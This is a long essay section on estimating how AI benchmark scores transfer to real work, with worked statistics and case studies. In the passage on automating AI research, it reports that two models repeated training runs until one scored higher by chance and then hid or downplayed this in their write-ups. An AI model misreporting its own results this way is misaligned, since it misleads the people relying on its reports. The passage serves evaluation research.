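Suppose benchmarks cover 10% of working hours, roughly what Mercor estimated for the United States, and an AI system succeeds at 80% of the covered work. If it fails at everything else, its success rate over all hours is 0.1 × 80%, or 8%. If it succeeds at everything else, the rate is 8% + 90%, or 98%. With a covered share $c$ and a success rate $s$ on the covered work, the success rate $S$ over all hours satisfies

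$$c\,s \;\le\; S \;\le\; c\,s + (1-c)$$

The width of this range is $1-c$, the uncovered share, regardless of the score. Even a perfect score on the covered work would leave a range of 10% to 100%.

The economist Charles Manski proposed this kind of analysis in 1989 for data with missing outcomes. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) recommends starting with it because it makes no assumption about why the outcomes are missing. According to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran had already used worst-case bounds for surveys in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often too wide to be useful.

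These bounds are also too wide to rank AI systems when coverage is low. If one system beats another by 20 points on the covered 10% of hours, its lead over all hours could be anywhere from −88 to +92 points. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (2024) uses the same kind of bounds to compare decision rules when some outcomes are unknown, and treats them as a baseline to tighten with further assumptions.

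One such assumption is that the system does no better on uncovered work than on covered work, which would cut the range to 8–80%. This is plausible if benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to check, but less so if their makers also removed tasks that models could already do. Assuming instead that the success rate on uncovered work is between 20% and 70% would give an overall range of 26–71%. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) narrows such ranges by assuming that similar cases have similar outcomes, which leaves less uncertainty about a task close to a tested one than about a task unlike any that were tested.

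The bounds require only the covered share and the score on covered work, but they can fail if either is wrong. For example, Mercor's threshold of five prompts is too low to establish a success rate. If an automatic grader accepts work that nobody would use, the true rate could be below the lower bound.

### Weighting by kind of task

Post-stratification, a standard method in opinion polling, replaces a benchmark's mix of tasks with the mix in the target population. Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks of three kinds, and a firm wants to know how well an AI system would do the firm's work.

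| Kind of task | Benchmark tasks | Share of benchmark | Share of firm's hours | System's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 160 | 80% | 10% | 70% |
| Analysis | 30 | 15% | 30% | 50% |
| Management | 10 | 5% | 60% | 30% |

The benchmark average is 0.80 × 70% + 0.15 × 50% + 0.05 × 30%, or 65%. The post-stratified estimate is

$$\hat{S} = \sum_g W_g\, \bar{s}_g$$

where $W_g$ is the share of the firm's hours spent on group $g$ and $\bar{s}_g$ is the success rate on the benchmark tasks in that group. This gives 0.10 × 70% + 0.30 × 50% + 0.60 × 30%, or 40%. The system's results are the same, but the firm does far more management and far less coding than the benchmark contains.

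Inverse-probability weighting applies the same correction to individual tasks. If task $i$ had a probability $\pi_i$ of entering the benchmark, it gets a weight of $1/\pi_i$:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{\sum_i s_i/\pi_i}{\sum_i 1/\pi_i}$$

Suppose the firm's work consists of 10,000 equally long tasks, of which 1,000 are coding, 3,000 are analysis and 6,000 are management. Each of the 160 coding tasks in the benchmark then stands for 6.25 of the firm's tasks, while each of the ten management tasks stands for 600. The weighted average is again 40%. This form lets researchers estimate $\pi_i$ from many properties at once, instead of sorting tasks into a few groups. They have to estimate it because benchmark makers seldom draw tasks with known probabilities.

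Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. If the benchmark tasks were a random sample within each group, the standard error would be about 3 points for the unweighted average and about 9 for the reweighted estimate. The reweighted estimate is as precise as one from a random sample of about 29 of the firm's tasks, because ten management tasks account for 60% of the weight. One more success among those ten would raise the estimate by 6 points.

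#### Covariate shift and overlap

Reweighting depends on two assumptions, which *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) sets out in a study of AI judges. One is covariate shift, which means that only the mix of tasks differs between the benchmark and the target, while the success rate on each kind of task stays the same. In the example, the firm's management tasks must be as hard for the system as the benchmark's. If the benchmark contains only short written exercises and the system would succeed at just 10% of the firm's real management work, the true rate is 28%, not 40%.

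The other assumption is overlap, which means that every kind of task in the target has some chance of being in the benchmark. Suppose the three kinds of work, in the same proportions, make up only 60% of the firm's hours, and the other 40% goes to meeting clients, which the benchmark doesn't test. Reweighting can't estimate performance in those meetings, because there are no results to give more weight to. The tested work contributes 0.6 × 40%, or 24 points, and the meetings contribute between 0 and 40 points, so the overall score could be anywhere from 24% to 64%.

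Making one assumption safer often makes the other less safe. If the firm divides management into 20 narrower kinds, the tasks within each will be more alike, but ten benchmark tasks will leave at least ten kinds untested.

Some evidence suggests that safety tests overlap poorly with real use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compared the wording of two sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The average similarity was about 0.18 among the test prompts and about 0.06 between test prompts and real requests. Some difference is expected because most users don't ask for anything harmful, and different wording doesn't prove that a model would behave differently. But a method that reweights the test prompts to resemble ordinary use would have few suitable prompts to work with.

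#### Attempts on AI benchmarks

*Importance Sampling is All You Need* (2025) tries to predict a model's score on a new coding benchmark without running any code. It converts the prompts from an old and a new benchmark into numerical features, estimates how common each kind of prompt is in each set, and reweights the old results to match the new set. Because both sets contain coding prompts, overlap between them is more plausible than overlap between coding and management tasks.

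*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) proposes that benchmark makers publish scores weighted for a few typical settings, along with the usual average. For MMLU, this would require the score in each academic subject and each subject's share of use in the setting. *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) gives an estimator for such scores that uses inexpensive signals to reduce noise.

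Subject scores are easy to get, but usage shares are not, because logs from different companies disagree and their labels are unreliable. Usage can also change in response to the system. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) points out that what people type next depends on the model's last answer, the product's design and their own way of working. Weights based on last year's product may therefore not suit this year's, even if the users are the same.

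### Selection diagrams and transportability

Reweighting can correct only for properties that someone has measured. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory, called transportability, that helps work out which properties matter. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) summarises it as a theory of when a causal relationship found in one setting remains valid in another.

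The theory uses selection diagrams, in which a researcher draws the variables and an arrow from each cause to its effect. In a simple diagram for an AI agent, arrows lead to success from the choice of system, the length of the task, and whether the agent can check its work as it goes, for example by running tests. The researcher then adds a square marker with an arrow to each variable whose distribution or causes may differ between the benchmark and the workplace. A researcher who leaves out a marker is making the substantial assumption that the variable behaves the same way in both places.

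#### A result that transports

Suppose the workplace has longer tasks than the benchmark and fewer that the agent can check. The diagram has markers on task length and ease of checking but none on success. In this case the transport formula is

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_{l,c} P(y \mid do(x), l, c)\; P^*(l,c)$$

Here $y$ is success, $l$ is task length and $c$ is ease of checking. Probabilities with an asterisk are for the workplace, and those without one are for the benchmark. The term $do(x)$ means that a researcher assigns system $x$ to the tasks, as in a benchmark. In ordinary use, people may save a stronger system for harder work.

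| Task | Success on benchmark | Share of benchmark | Share of workplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, easy to check | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Short, hard to check | 60% | 10% | 30% |
| Long, easy to check | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Long, hard to check | 20% | 10% | 40% |

The system scores 72% on the benchmark, and the formula predicts 45% in the workplace. The arithmetic is the same as in post-stratification, but the diagram shows why these two properties are enough. If the workplace also dealt with different subjects, the weights would have to include subject only if it affected success.

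The formula also depends on overlap, meaning that the benchmark must include every type of task found in the workplace. If the benchmark had no tasks that are both long and hard to check, 40% of the workplace's tasks would have no success rate, and the prediction would become a range from 37% to 77%.

#### A result that does not

Now suppose a program grades the benchmark and a manager judges the work in the workplace. Even for tasks of the same length and ease of checking, the chance of success may differ between the two settings, so the diagram needs a marker on success. If the manager accepts exactly the work the program would pass, the workplace success rate is 45%. If the manager rejects half of that work, the rate is 22.5%. The benchmark data are the same in both cases, so reweighting them cannot determine which rate is right.

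The firm could solve this problem by having its managers grade a random sample of the system's benchmark answers of each type. It could then use success rates based on their grades in the formula, in place of the program's. METR did something similar when it asked software maintainers to review patches. A ranking would not need this correction if managers rejected the same share of every system's passing work.

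#### Deciding where the markers go

Drawing a selection diagram doesn't test its assumptions, and for language models it is hard to be sure that no marker is missing. According to *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026), a test result carries over to a new setting if the model's behaviour depends only on the features that affect the outcome's value. But a language model's input also includes the wording and layout of a task, so the model could make different decisions in two workplaces that offer the same choices with the same consequences but describe them differently.

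Reweighting may also need to account for familiarity with the test. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) reports on planning agents from 20 teams, whose average score was 11.3 points lower on private tests than on public ones. The two rankings were correlated, so the public scores predicted the agents' private rankings better than their private scores. If the drop came from teams adjusting their agents to the public test, weighting tasks by length or subject would not remove it.

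Applying a benchmark score to the workplace may also be only one step in a longer argument. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives the example of a firm that combines a language model's benchmark result with a separate study of lawyers using AI. Both findings can be correct without supporting a conclusion about the firm's finished work. The benchmark may have tested the model alone on questions that came with the relevant texts, while the lawyers used a product that searched for texts, and they then reviewed its answers. Makers of legal research tools had advertised that the tools' design kept them free of invented content, but a later evaluation found such content in answers to more than 17% of queries.

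Reynolds recommends checking whether the system, tasks, conditions, outcome and period at each step match those at the next. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) similarly recommends that researchers state the people, tasks, workplace and version of the AI system to which their findings should apply. A reader needs this information to draw a selection diagram.

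### Predicting success from a task's demands

Instead of sorting tasks into groups, researchers can describe each task by the abilities it requires, and predict success even for a combination of demands that no benchmark contains. The best-known method is ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels. It comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. It works as follows:

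1. The researchers wrote instructions for rating a task on 18 scales, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is and how much work it involves.
2. A language model rated 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks on every scale. A puzzle about what someone falsely believes, for example, might get 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.
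3. Fifteen language models attempted the items.
4. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, to predict success from an item's 18 ratings and a further rating of how hard the answer is to guess.
5. To predict the result on a new item, the language model rates it and the random forest estimates the chance of success. Nobody has to run or grade the item.

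The ratings also help explain failures. Zhou and colleagues define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. If a task requires level 4 on a scale where the model's ability is 2, the model will probably fail, however strong it is on the other scales.

#### Results on unseen benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues tested the method by hiding some of the results and predicting them. They measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher prediction than a randomly chosen failure. AUROC ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect sorting. The table compares ADeLe with two predictors that use the text of an item instead of ratings. The figures are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward the stronger ones.

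| Predictor | New items from known tasks | Unseen tasks | Unseen benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADeLe's ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Language model trained on the text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| Word statistics of the text | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

ADeLe lost the least accuracy when tested on unseen benchmarks, which suggests that its ratings describe something more general than the style of particular tests. Its predicted probabilities on those benchmarks also differed from the actual success rates by only about 4 percentage points on average. But it was less accurate for the strongest models. For OpenAI's o1, the AUROC fell from 0.85 on known tasks to 0.71 on unseen benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline partly to a shortage of very hard items and to benchmarks whose demands don't overlap.

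Microsoft's article about the research, *ADeLe*, says the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o. This is probably the method's AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items from known tasks. If so, it is not the share of correct predictions, and it overstates how well the method does on unseen benchmarks, where its AUROC for GPT-4o was 0.83. For comparison, GPT-4o succeeded at 71% of the items, so always predicting success would be 71% accurate.

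#### What the ratings leave out

The unseen benchmarks in this test are still text benchmarks with automatic grading. The results are therefore good evidence that ADeLe can predict performance on one such benchmark from others, but they don't show whether it can predict performance on work that has no benchmark. The scales leave out robotics and images, and only about 300 items place much demand on understanding other people. A firm could have a language model rate all of its tasks, but the ratings for a difficult client meeting would leave out the client's mood and the months of contact before the meeting.

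Using a random forest as the predictor creates another problem, because it can't continue a trend beyond its training data. If a task is harder than every training item, the forest's prediction will be about the same as for the hardest training items, so it will tend to overestimate success on such tasks.

Even so, ADeLe can make predictions that a single capability index can't, because it can estimate how hard a benchmark is from the text of the items alone. The Epoch Capabilities Index needs some scores on the benchmark first. The ADeLe Team also says that the scale of such an index shifts as new models and benchmarks are added, whereas ADeLe estimates each model's abilities from that model's results alone. But ADeLe's first version dates from March 2025, and the team says it needs updating for the much stronger models and agents released since.

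#### Later work on agents

*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) extends the approach from what models can do to how they tend to behave. Two other 2026 studies apply similar methods to AI agents, which are closer to workplace use than models that answer single questions.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, predicted results on coding benchmarks from features such as the problem statement, the surrounding code, the tests and the human solution. They trained the predictor on three benchmarks and applied it to a fourth. The AUROC was 0.70 for SWE-bench Pro and 0.74 for GSO, a test of making programs run faster. A baseline that used only each model's past success rate reached 0.57 and 0.64, and a model fitted to the actual results reached 0.91. The predictor therefore closed less than half of the gap between the baseline and the fitted model. It would also be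 hard to use for other kinds of work, because tasks that no program can grade have no tests to use as features.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) used 5,230 tasks from 17 agent benchmarks in areas including web browsing, mathematics and cybersecurity. It found that AUROC can be high even for a predictor with no information about individual tasks. When Krsteski and Meyer assigned every task the same difficulty, the AUROC was still 0.72, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Assigning each task its benchmark's average difficulty raised it to 0.81. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model, so differences between models could not inflate their results, but differences between easy and hard benchmarks could.

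Krsteski and Meyer therefore measured how well they could rank the tasks within a benchmark by difficulty. The rank correlation was 0.40 when the training data included similar tasks and 0.23 for an unseen benchmark. If difficulty follows a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 puts two tasks in the right order about 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Predictions this weak can help a benchmark maker choose which tasks to try first, but they can't support a claim about whether a system could do a particular untested job.

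### A few human grades and many cheap scores

A researcher who can run some new tests can rely less on such assumptions. If they draw 100 tasks at random from the target population and have experts grade the results, the usual 95% margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way. That is far narrower than the 90-point range from the worst-case bounds, and it doesn't require assuming that tested and untested tasks are alike. However, preparing and grading the tasks is expensive.

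Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses cheap scores to get more precision from a small number of expensive ones. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes a typical use in AI evaluation, in which experts grade a few answers and another AI model grades many. The estimator, in the form given by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), is

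$$\hat{S} = \frac{\lambda}{U}\sum_{j=1}^{U} g_j \;+\; \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\left(z_i - \lambda g_i\right)$$

where $z_i$ is the human grade for one of $L$ tasks, and $g_i$ is the cheap score for the same task. The first sum covers $U$ other tasks that have only cheap scores. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the estimate relies on the cheap scores. If it is 0, the estimate is just the average human grade.

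Suppose an AI judge accepts the system's work on 700 of 1,000 tasks. On 50 more tasks, drawn at random from the same population, it accepts 34 results, and human experts accept 22 of those 34 and none of the other 16. The judge's acceptance rate on these 50 tasks is 68% and the experts' is 44%, so the judge overestimates by 24 points on average. With $\lambda$ at 1, the estimate is 70% minus 24 points, or 46%. The estimate isn't biased, even though the judge accepts far too many results, because the human grades are used to measure the judge's error.

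The gain in precision is modest. The 50 human grades alone have a standard error of 7.0 points. Adding the judge's scores reduces it to 6.2 points, and setting $\lambda$ to about 0.6 reduces it further, to 5.7. This is as precise as about 77 human grades, so the judge saves about 27. The saving would be larger if the judge agreed with the experts more often, and zero if its scores were unrelated to theirs.

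Researchers could use ADeLe's prediction instead of a judge's score, and they can get that prediction from the text of a task without running it. A study could rate every task in a large occupational list this way and then have experts test a random sample of them. If the predictions were poor for unfamiliar kinds of work, the confidence interval would be wider but the estimate would still be unbiased.

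#### When the human-graded tasks are not random

The estimator mainly requires that the human-graded tasks come from the same population as the rest. If experts grade only the tasks that are easy to prepare, the judge's measured error may not apply to other tasks. Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, simulated this problem using ratings of AI answers. When the people and answers in the rated sample differed from those in the target population, two versions of prediction-powered inference produced confidence intervals that often missed the true average.

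Their alternative combines prediction with reweighting:

$$\hat{S} = \frac{1}{N_t}\sum_{i=1}^{N_t} \hat{m}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{j=1}^{N_s} \hat{a}_j\left(z_j - \hat{m}_j\right)$$

The first sum is the average predicted grade, $\hat{m}_i$, over the $N_t$ cases in the target. The second corrects the predictions using $N_s$ human-graded cases, with weights $\hat{a}_j$ that make those cases resemble the target. The full version also adjusts for ratings that people didn't complete. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because it works if either the predictions or the weights are good enough. The errors in the second sum average out to zero if the predictions are right, and the second sum removes the predictions' errors if the weights are right.

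Doubly robust estimates still require overlap, and success on a given kind of task must still be the same in both settings. They can also fail in small samples. *OTROPE* (2026) shows that doubly robust estimates for language models can become biased and highly variable when there are few human grades. It proposes weights based on how close the answers are in meaning, and reports that these can sometimes make a group of weaker AI judges as useful as a stronger one.

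#### Reusing old human grades

Another way to save money is to assume that an automatic rater's errors on past models are a guide to its errors on a new one. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) does this with Arena, the site where people vote for the better of two AI answers. It compares each earlier model's win rate in human votes with its win rate according to the rater, then uses the spread of these gaps to put an interval around the rater's result for a new model. The method assumes that the new model is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that there is no reason in advance to expect the rater to do unusually badly on it. A developer could break this assumption by training a model to score well with the rater.

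*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) includes a test for such failures. The researchers learned how a cheap score relates to an expensive one on 4,961 Arena prompts, then checked whether the relationship held for other versions of an AI system. It held for a copy of the original, a more expensive model and a version with different instructions. It failed for a version designed to be unhelpful, whose expensive scores averaged 0.31 lower than predicted. Because the expensive scores came from GPT-5 and not from people, the study tests the statistical method but not how well AI judges agree with humans. When a version fails the test, the researchers recommend collecting new expensive scores for it or making no claim about its average expensive score.

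Many of these methods also assume that the choice of what to grade doesn't depend on earlier results. Sites that compare models often violate this assumption by using earlier results to choose the next pair. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adapts the estimator for rankings made this way.

Even a random sample of real work would include some tasks that nobody can turn into a fair test, such as winning a family's trust over several months. Suppose 20 of 100 sampled tasks can't be tested fairly, and the system succeeds at 40 of the other 80. Dropping the 20 and reporting 50% would assume that they are no harder than the rest. Without that assumption, the success rate in the sample could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, before allowing for sampling error.

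## Past predictions from benchmark scores to new kinds of task

We can judge whether benchmark scores carry over to new kinds of task partly by checking how earlier predictions turned out. A prediction that AI will take over some kind of work can fail because the AI can't do the work, or because of cost, regulation or people's reluctance to use AI. In those last three cases, the score may still have been a good guide to ability.

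### Quiz shows, photographs and hospitals

In February 2011 IBM's question-answering system Watson beat two champions of the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, winning $77,147 to their $24,000 and $21,600. Within days IBM announced a project with the speech-recognition company Nuance to use Watson in medicine. IBM expected the first products in 18 to 24 months.

A quiz clue usually has one short answer that someone has already written down, whereas a cancer patient's records may be incomplete and doctors may disagree about the best treatment. In 2018 Ross and Swetlitz reported in the medical news outlet STAT that IBM's internal documents described unsafe and incorrect advice from its cancer product, Watson for Oncology. They also reported that the product was trained on a small number of invented patients instead of real ones.

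In a Chinese study, Watson's advice agreed with the doctors' choices for 96% of ovarian cancer patients but only 12% of stomach cancer patients. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, and some of the difference came from local treatments that American doctors rarely used. But IBM's prediction was clearly wrong about the level of performance. We can't check whether it was right about rank or trend, because the quiz compared one AI system with two people on one occasion.

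The best-known Watson failure was a separate project at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas, which spent $62 million on it and then shelved it. This failure is weaker evidence about Watson's ability, because university auditors criticised how the hospital had bought and managed the system but gave no opinion on whether it worked.

Radiology is a more mixed case. By 2015 the best neural network had an error rate of about 3.6% on ImageNet with five guesses per photograph, compared with about 5% for a trained human tester. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose students had started the rapid progress on ImageNet, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists. He expected deep learning to outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten.

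American hospitals offered a record 1,208 radiology training positions in 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress*. Hinton told the *New York Times* that year that he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

He was partly right about ability. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI alone read chest X-rays better than radiologists did, whether or not the radiologists had AI assistance. But scores often fall at hospitals that didn't supply the training data. Zech and colleagues showed in 2018 that a pneumonia detector's AUROC fell from 0.931 on scans from the institutions that supplied its training data to 0.815 on scans from another institution.

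The forecast about jobs also assumed that reading images was most of the work. In one study that Mousa describes, radiologists spent 36% of their time reading images. Rules about who may sign a report, and who is liable for a mistake, would keep radiologists employed for a while even if AI read every scan better than they did. The number of radiologists is therefore a poor measure of how well AI reads scans.

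### Medical exams and the public

Language models have passed medical licensing exams, and some people have proposed chatbots as a "new front door" to healthcare. Bean and colleagues tested that idea with 1,298 UK adults in 2024. Each participant read up to two of ten scenarios, chose a level of care from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that led to that choice. Three groups each used a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and health websites.

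The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the three models, and to a language model that played the patient and asked one of them for help.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patient using a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real person using a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

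The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people with chatbots, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

In conversation, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of cases on average, about 26 percentage points less often than when they were given the full scenario. Many people had left out important symptoms. People's final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which only about a third were correct, and people were little better than chance at picking the right ones. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly sent to emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

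Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on their own task. Results with simulated patients were weakly related to real people's choices of care and unrelated to the conditions those people named.

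The predicted performance was therefore far too high, and the predicted ranking of the models may also have been wrong. Command R+ named a relevant condition least often alone (90.8%) and mentioned one most often in conversation (73.2%), although the differences between models in conversation were small enough to be due to chance. The study covered one set of models at one time, so it can't be used to test for a trend. Newer models may ask better questions, but measuring that requires tests with people.

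*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) explains why the exam was such a poor guide. Doctors normally have to draw the relevant facts out of a patient, and this is a large part of diagnosis. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, doctors' diagnoses from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. An exam question supplies the history already written out, so it doesn't test the ability to obtain it. Slow adoption can't explain the result, since everyone in the three groups used a model.

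### Coding scores and developers' time

By August 2025 the best models scored around 70–75% on SWE-bench Verified, according to METR's *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*. Such scores gave people reason to expect that the models would save programmers a lot of time. For a METR trial run between February and June 2025, experts in economics and machine learning predicted that AI would cut the time for each task by roughly 40%. The participating developers expected to be about 24% faster.

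*Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) describes a METR trial in which sixteen developers listed 246 issues from open-source projects they had worked on for about five years on average. METR randomly decided, for each issue, whether the developer could use AI. Developers took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39% longer), but afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster.

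An AI that often succeeds can still waste time. Suppose an issue takes an hour by hand, and instructing an AI and checking its work takes half an hour. If the AI succeeds 40% of the time and the developer does the work by hand when it fails, an issue takes an average of 30 + 0.6 × 60, or 66 minutes, which is 10% slower. At a success rate of 70%, the average is 48 minutes, which is 20% faster. A moderate error in the expected success rate can therefore turn a predicted speedup into a slowdown.

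METR's screen recordings suggested several other causes. The developers often knew the solution already, so explaining it to an AI took longer than typing it, and they kept using AI where it didn't help. Becker adds that AI work can slow down the next task, because the developer has to reconstruct what the AI did. He also stresses that the developers were unusually experienced and their projects unusually large. The forecasts were wrong about how much AI would help this group, but the trial did not rank models or measure progress.

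The follow-up had its own selection problem. METR (2026) recruited 57 developers for a second experiment, which began in August 2025, ten of whom had taken part in the first. The returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were an estimated 4% faster with AI, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. But 30% to 50% of the developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

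Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time by 60% on 30 of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 18%. If the developer doesn't submit 20 of those 30 tasks, the average saving on the 80 submitted is only 7.5%. METR also lost developers who refused to do any work without AI, and it believes its estimates probably understate the benefit. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an independent reanalysis, estimated speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

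People also care about benefits other than time saved. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking how much more value they created with AI, since people with AI may take on work they would otherwise have skipped.

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, calls SWE-bench a reliable proxy for AI's effect on software engineering. He cites Claude Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% and says that most of the people he meets at leading AI companies and around Silicon Valley now write all their code through AI. Those people are not a random sample of programmers, and the first trial showed that developers can use AI without saving time. But some developers in METR's second experiment refused to give up AI, which supports his view. The scores most likely predicted the direction of change correctly but were a poor guide to its size in early 2025.

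### Inventing a training method

Clark also argues that coding ability already automates a major part of AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports a test of a different part, the invention of new methods. Owen and Bye asked two models to find a better way to train a language model after its initial training. For comparison they used SDPO, a technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Human researchers had recently published SDPO, and the two models had never seen it.

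Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. The method also seemed to be based on existing work.

Both models' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The models repeated nearly identical training runs until a run scored higher by chance. Claude Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. A reader who trusted the write-ups would have reached the wrong conclusion, so the effort of checking them is part of the result, as it was for METR's developers.

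Newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but the published technique was probably in its training data and it reproduced part of it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement the technique and stopped after several failed experiments, so implementing the idea was difficult too, not just having it.

The models performed below the level expected by anyone who thought strong coding scores would bring research ability. But this is a single test, and it compares the models with published methods, which are better than what most research projects produce. A typical human team with the same budget might also have fallen well short. Owen and Bye write that progress has been very fast and that recent models score far better than models of a year earlier would have.

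### Forecasts that were too low

Each game in ARC-AGI-3 shows a grid of coloured cells without instructions, so a player has to discover both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many moves the player needs compared with people. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and leading models scored under 1%.

Several publications drew broad conclusions from results like these. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had said in January that success would require new AI capabilities, including exploration, planning and memory. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) concluded from low scores on a preview that AI lacked the ability to learn independently. The launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), described AI reasoning as still tied to the knowledge and kinds of problem in a model's training. The foundation also expected AI to need many more moves than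 people even when it solved a game.

In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3's standard set-up and 99.9% on one adapted to OpenAI's models (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). On the adapted set-up it used fewer moves than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation about moves had been wrong. By November GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100% on the adapted set-up (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). It scored 70.3% on the standard one (ARC Prize results, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026).

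The standard set-up keeps only the notes a model chooses to write down. The adapted one also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The difference matters most at low reasoning effort, where GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard set-up and 98.0% on the adapted one. Similar changes had already raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026).

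In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credits the near-perfect result to the set-up. The set-up can explain the difference between GPT-6 Astra's two scores, but not most of the progress since March, because the best score on the standard set-up also rose from under 1% to 62.7% in less than six months.

The March scores accurately measured what models could do on the test in March, but it was a mistake to expect the gap to last. The test's makers had looked for games that models at the time would fail, so the low early scores gave little indication of how soon models would pass.

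A high ARC-AGI-3 score could instead lead people to overestimate how well a model handles open-ended work. When GPT-6 Astra's results came out, *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) predicted that the model would have many problems with such work in the real world. Epoch AI soon tried the model on its own staff's tasks, and it completed none of them to the standard expected of an employee, which supported the prediction. ARC Prize makes a similar point about its own test, whose games have fixed rules and definite goals.

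Mathematics has also moved faster than some experts expected. After AI reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said that when he arrived at university with his own Olympiad gold medal, he was no help to the researchers there. In August 2026 Epoch AI wrote that AI's mathematical insights so far seemed to be the kind that people regularly have.

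Two months later OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how closely computers can approximate the best solution to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, also found with AI, followed in November. Buzzard was right that a contest medal didn't amount to research ability in 2025, but AI systems were not many years away from doing research.

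Contest problems and famous open problems differ greatly in length and originality, but a program can check a formal proof of either. OpenAI, for example, published its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in a form that the proof checker Lean can verify. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can move to much harder tasks if the results can still be checked. It is weaker evidence about work such as inventing a training method, where each experiment is expensive and a chance result can be mistaken for progress.

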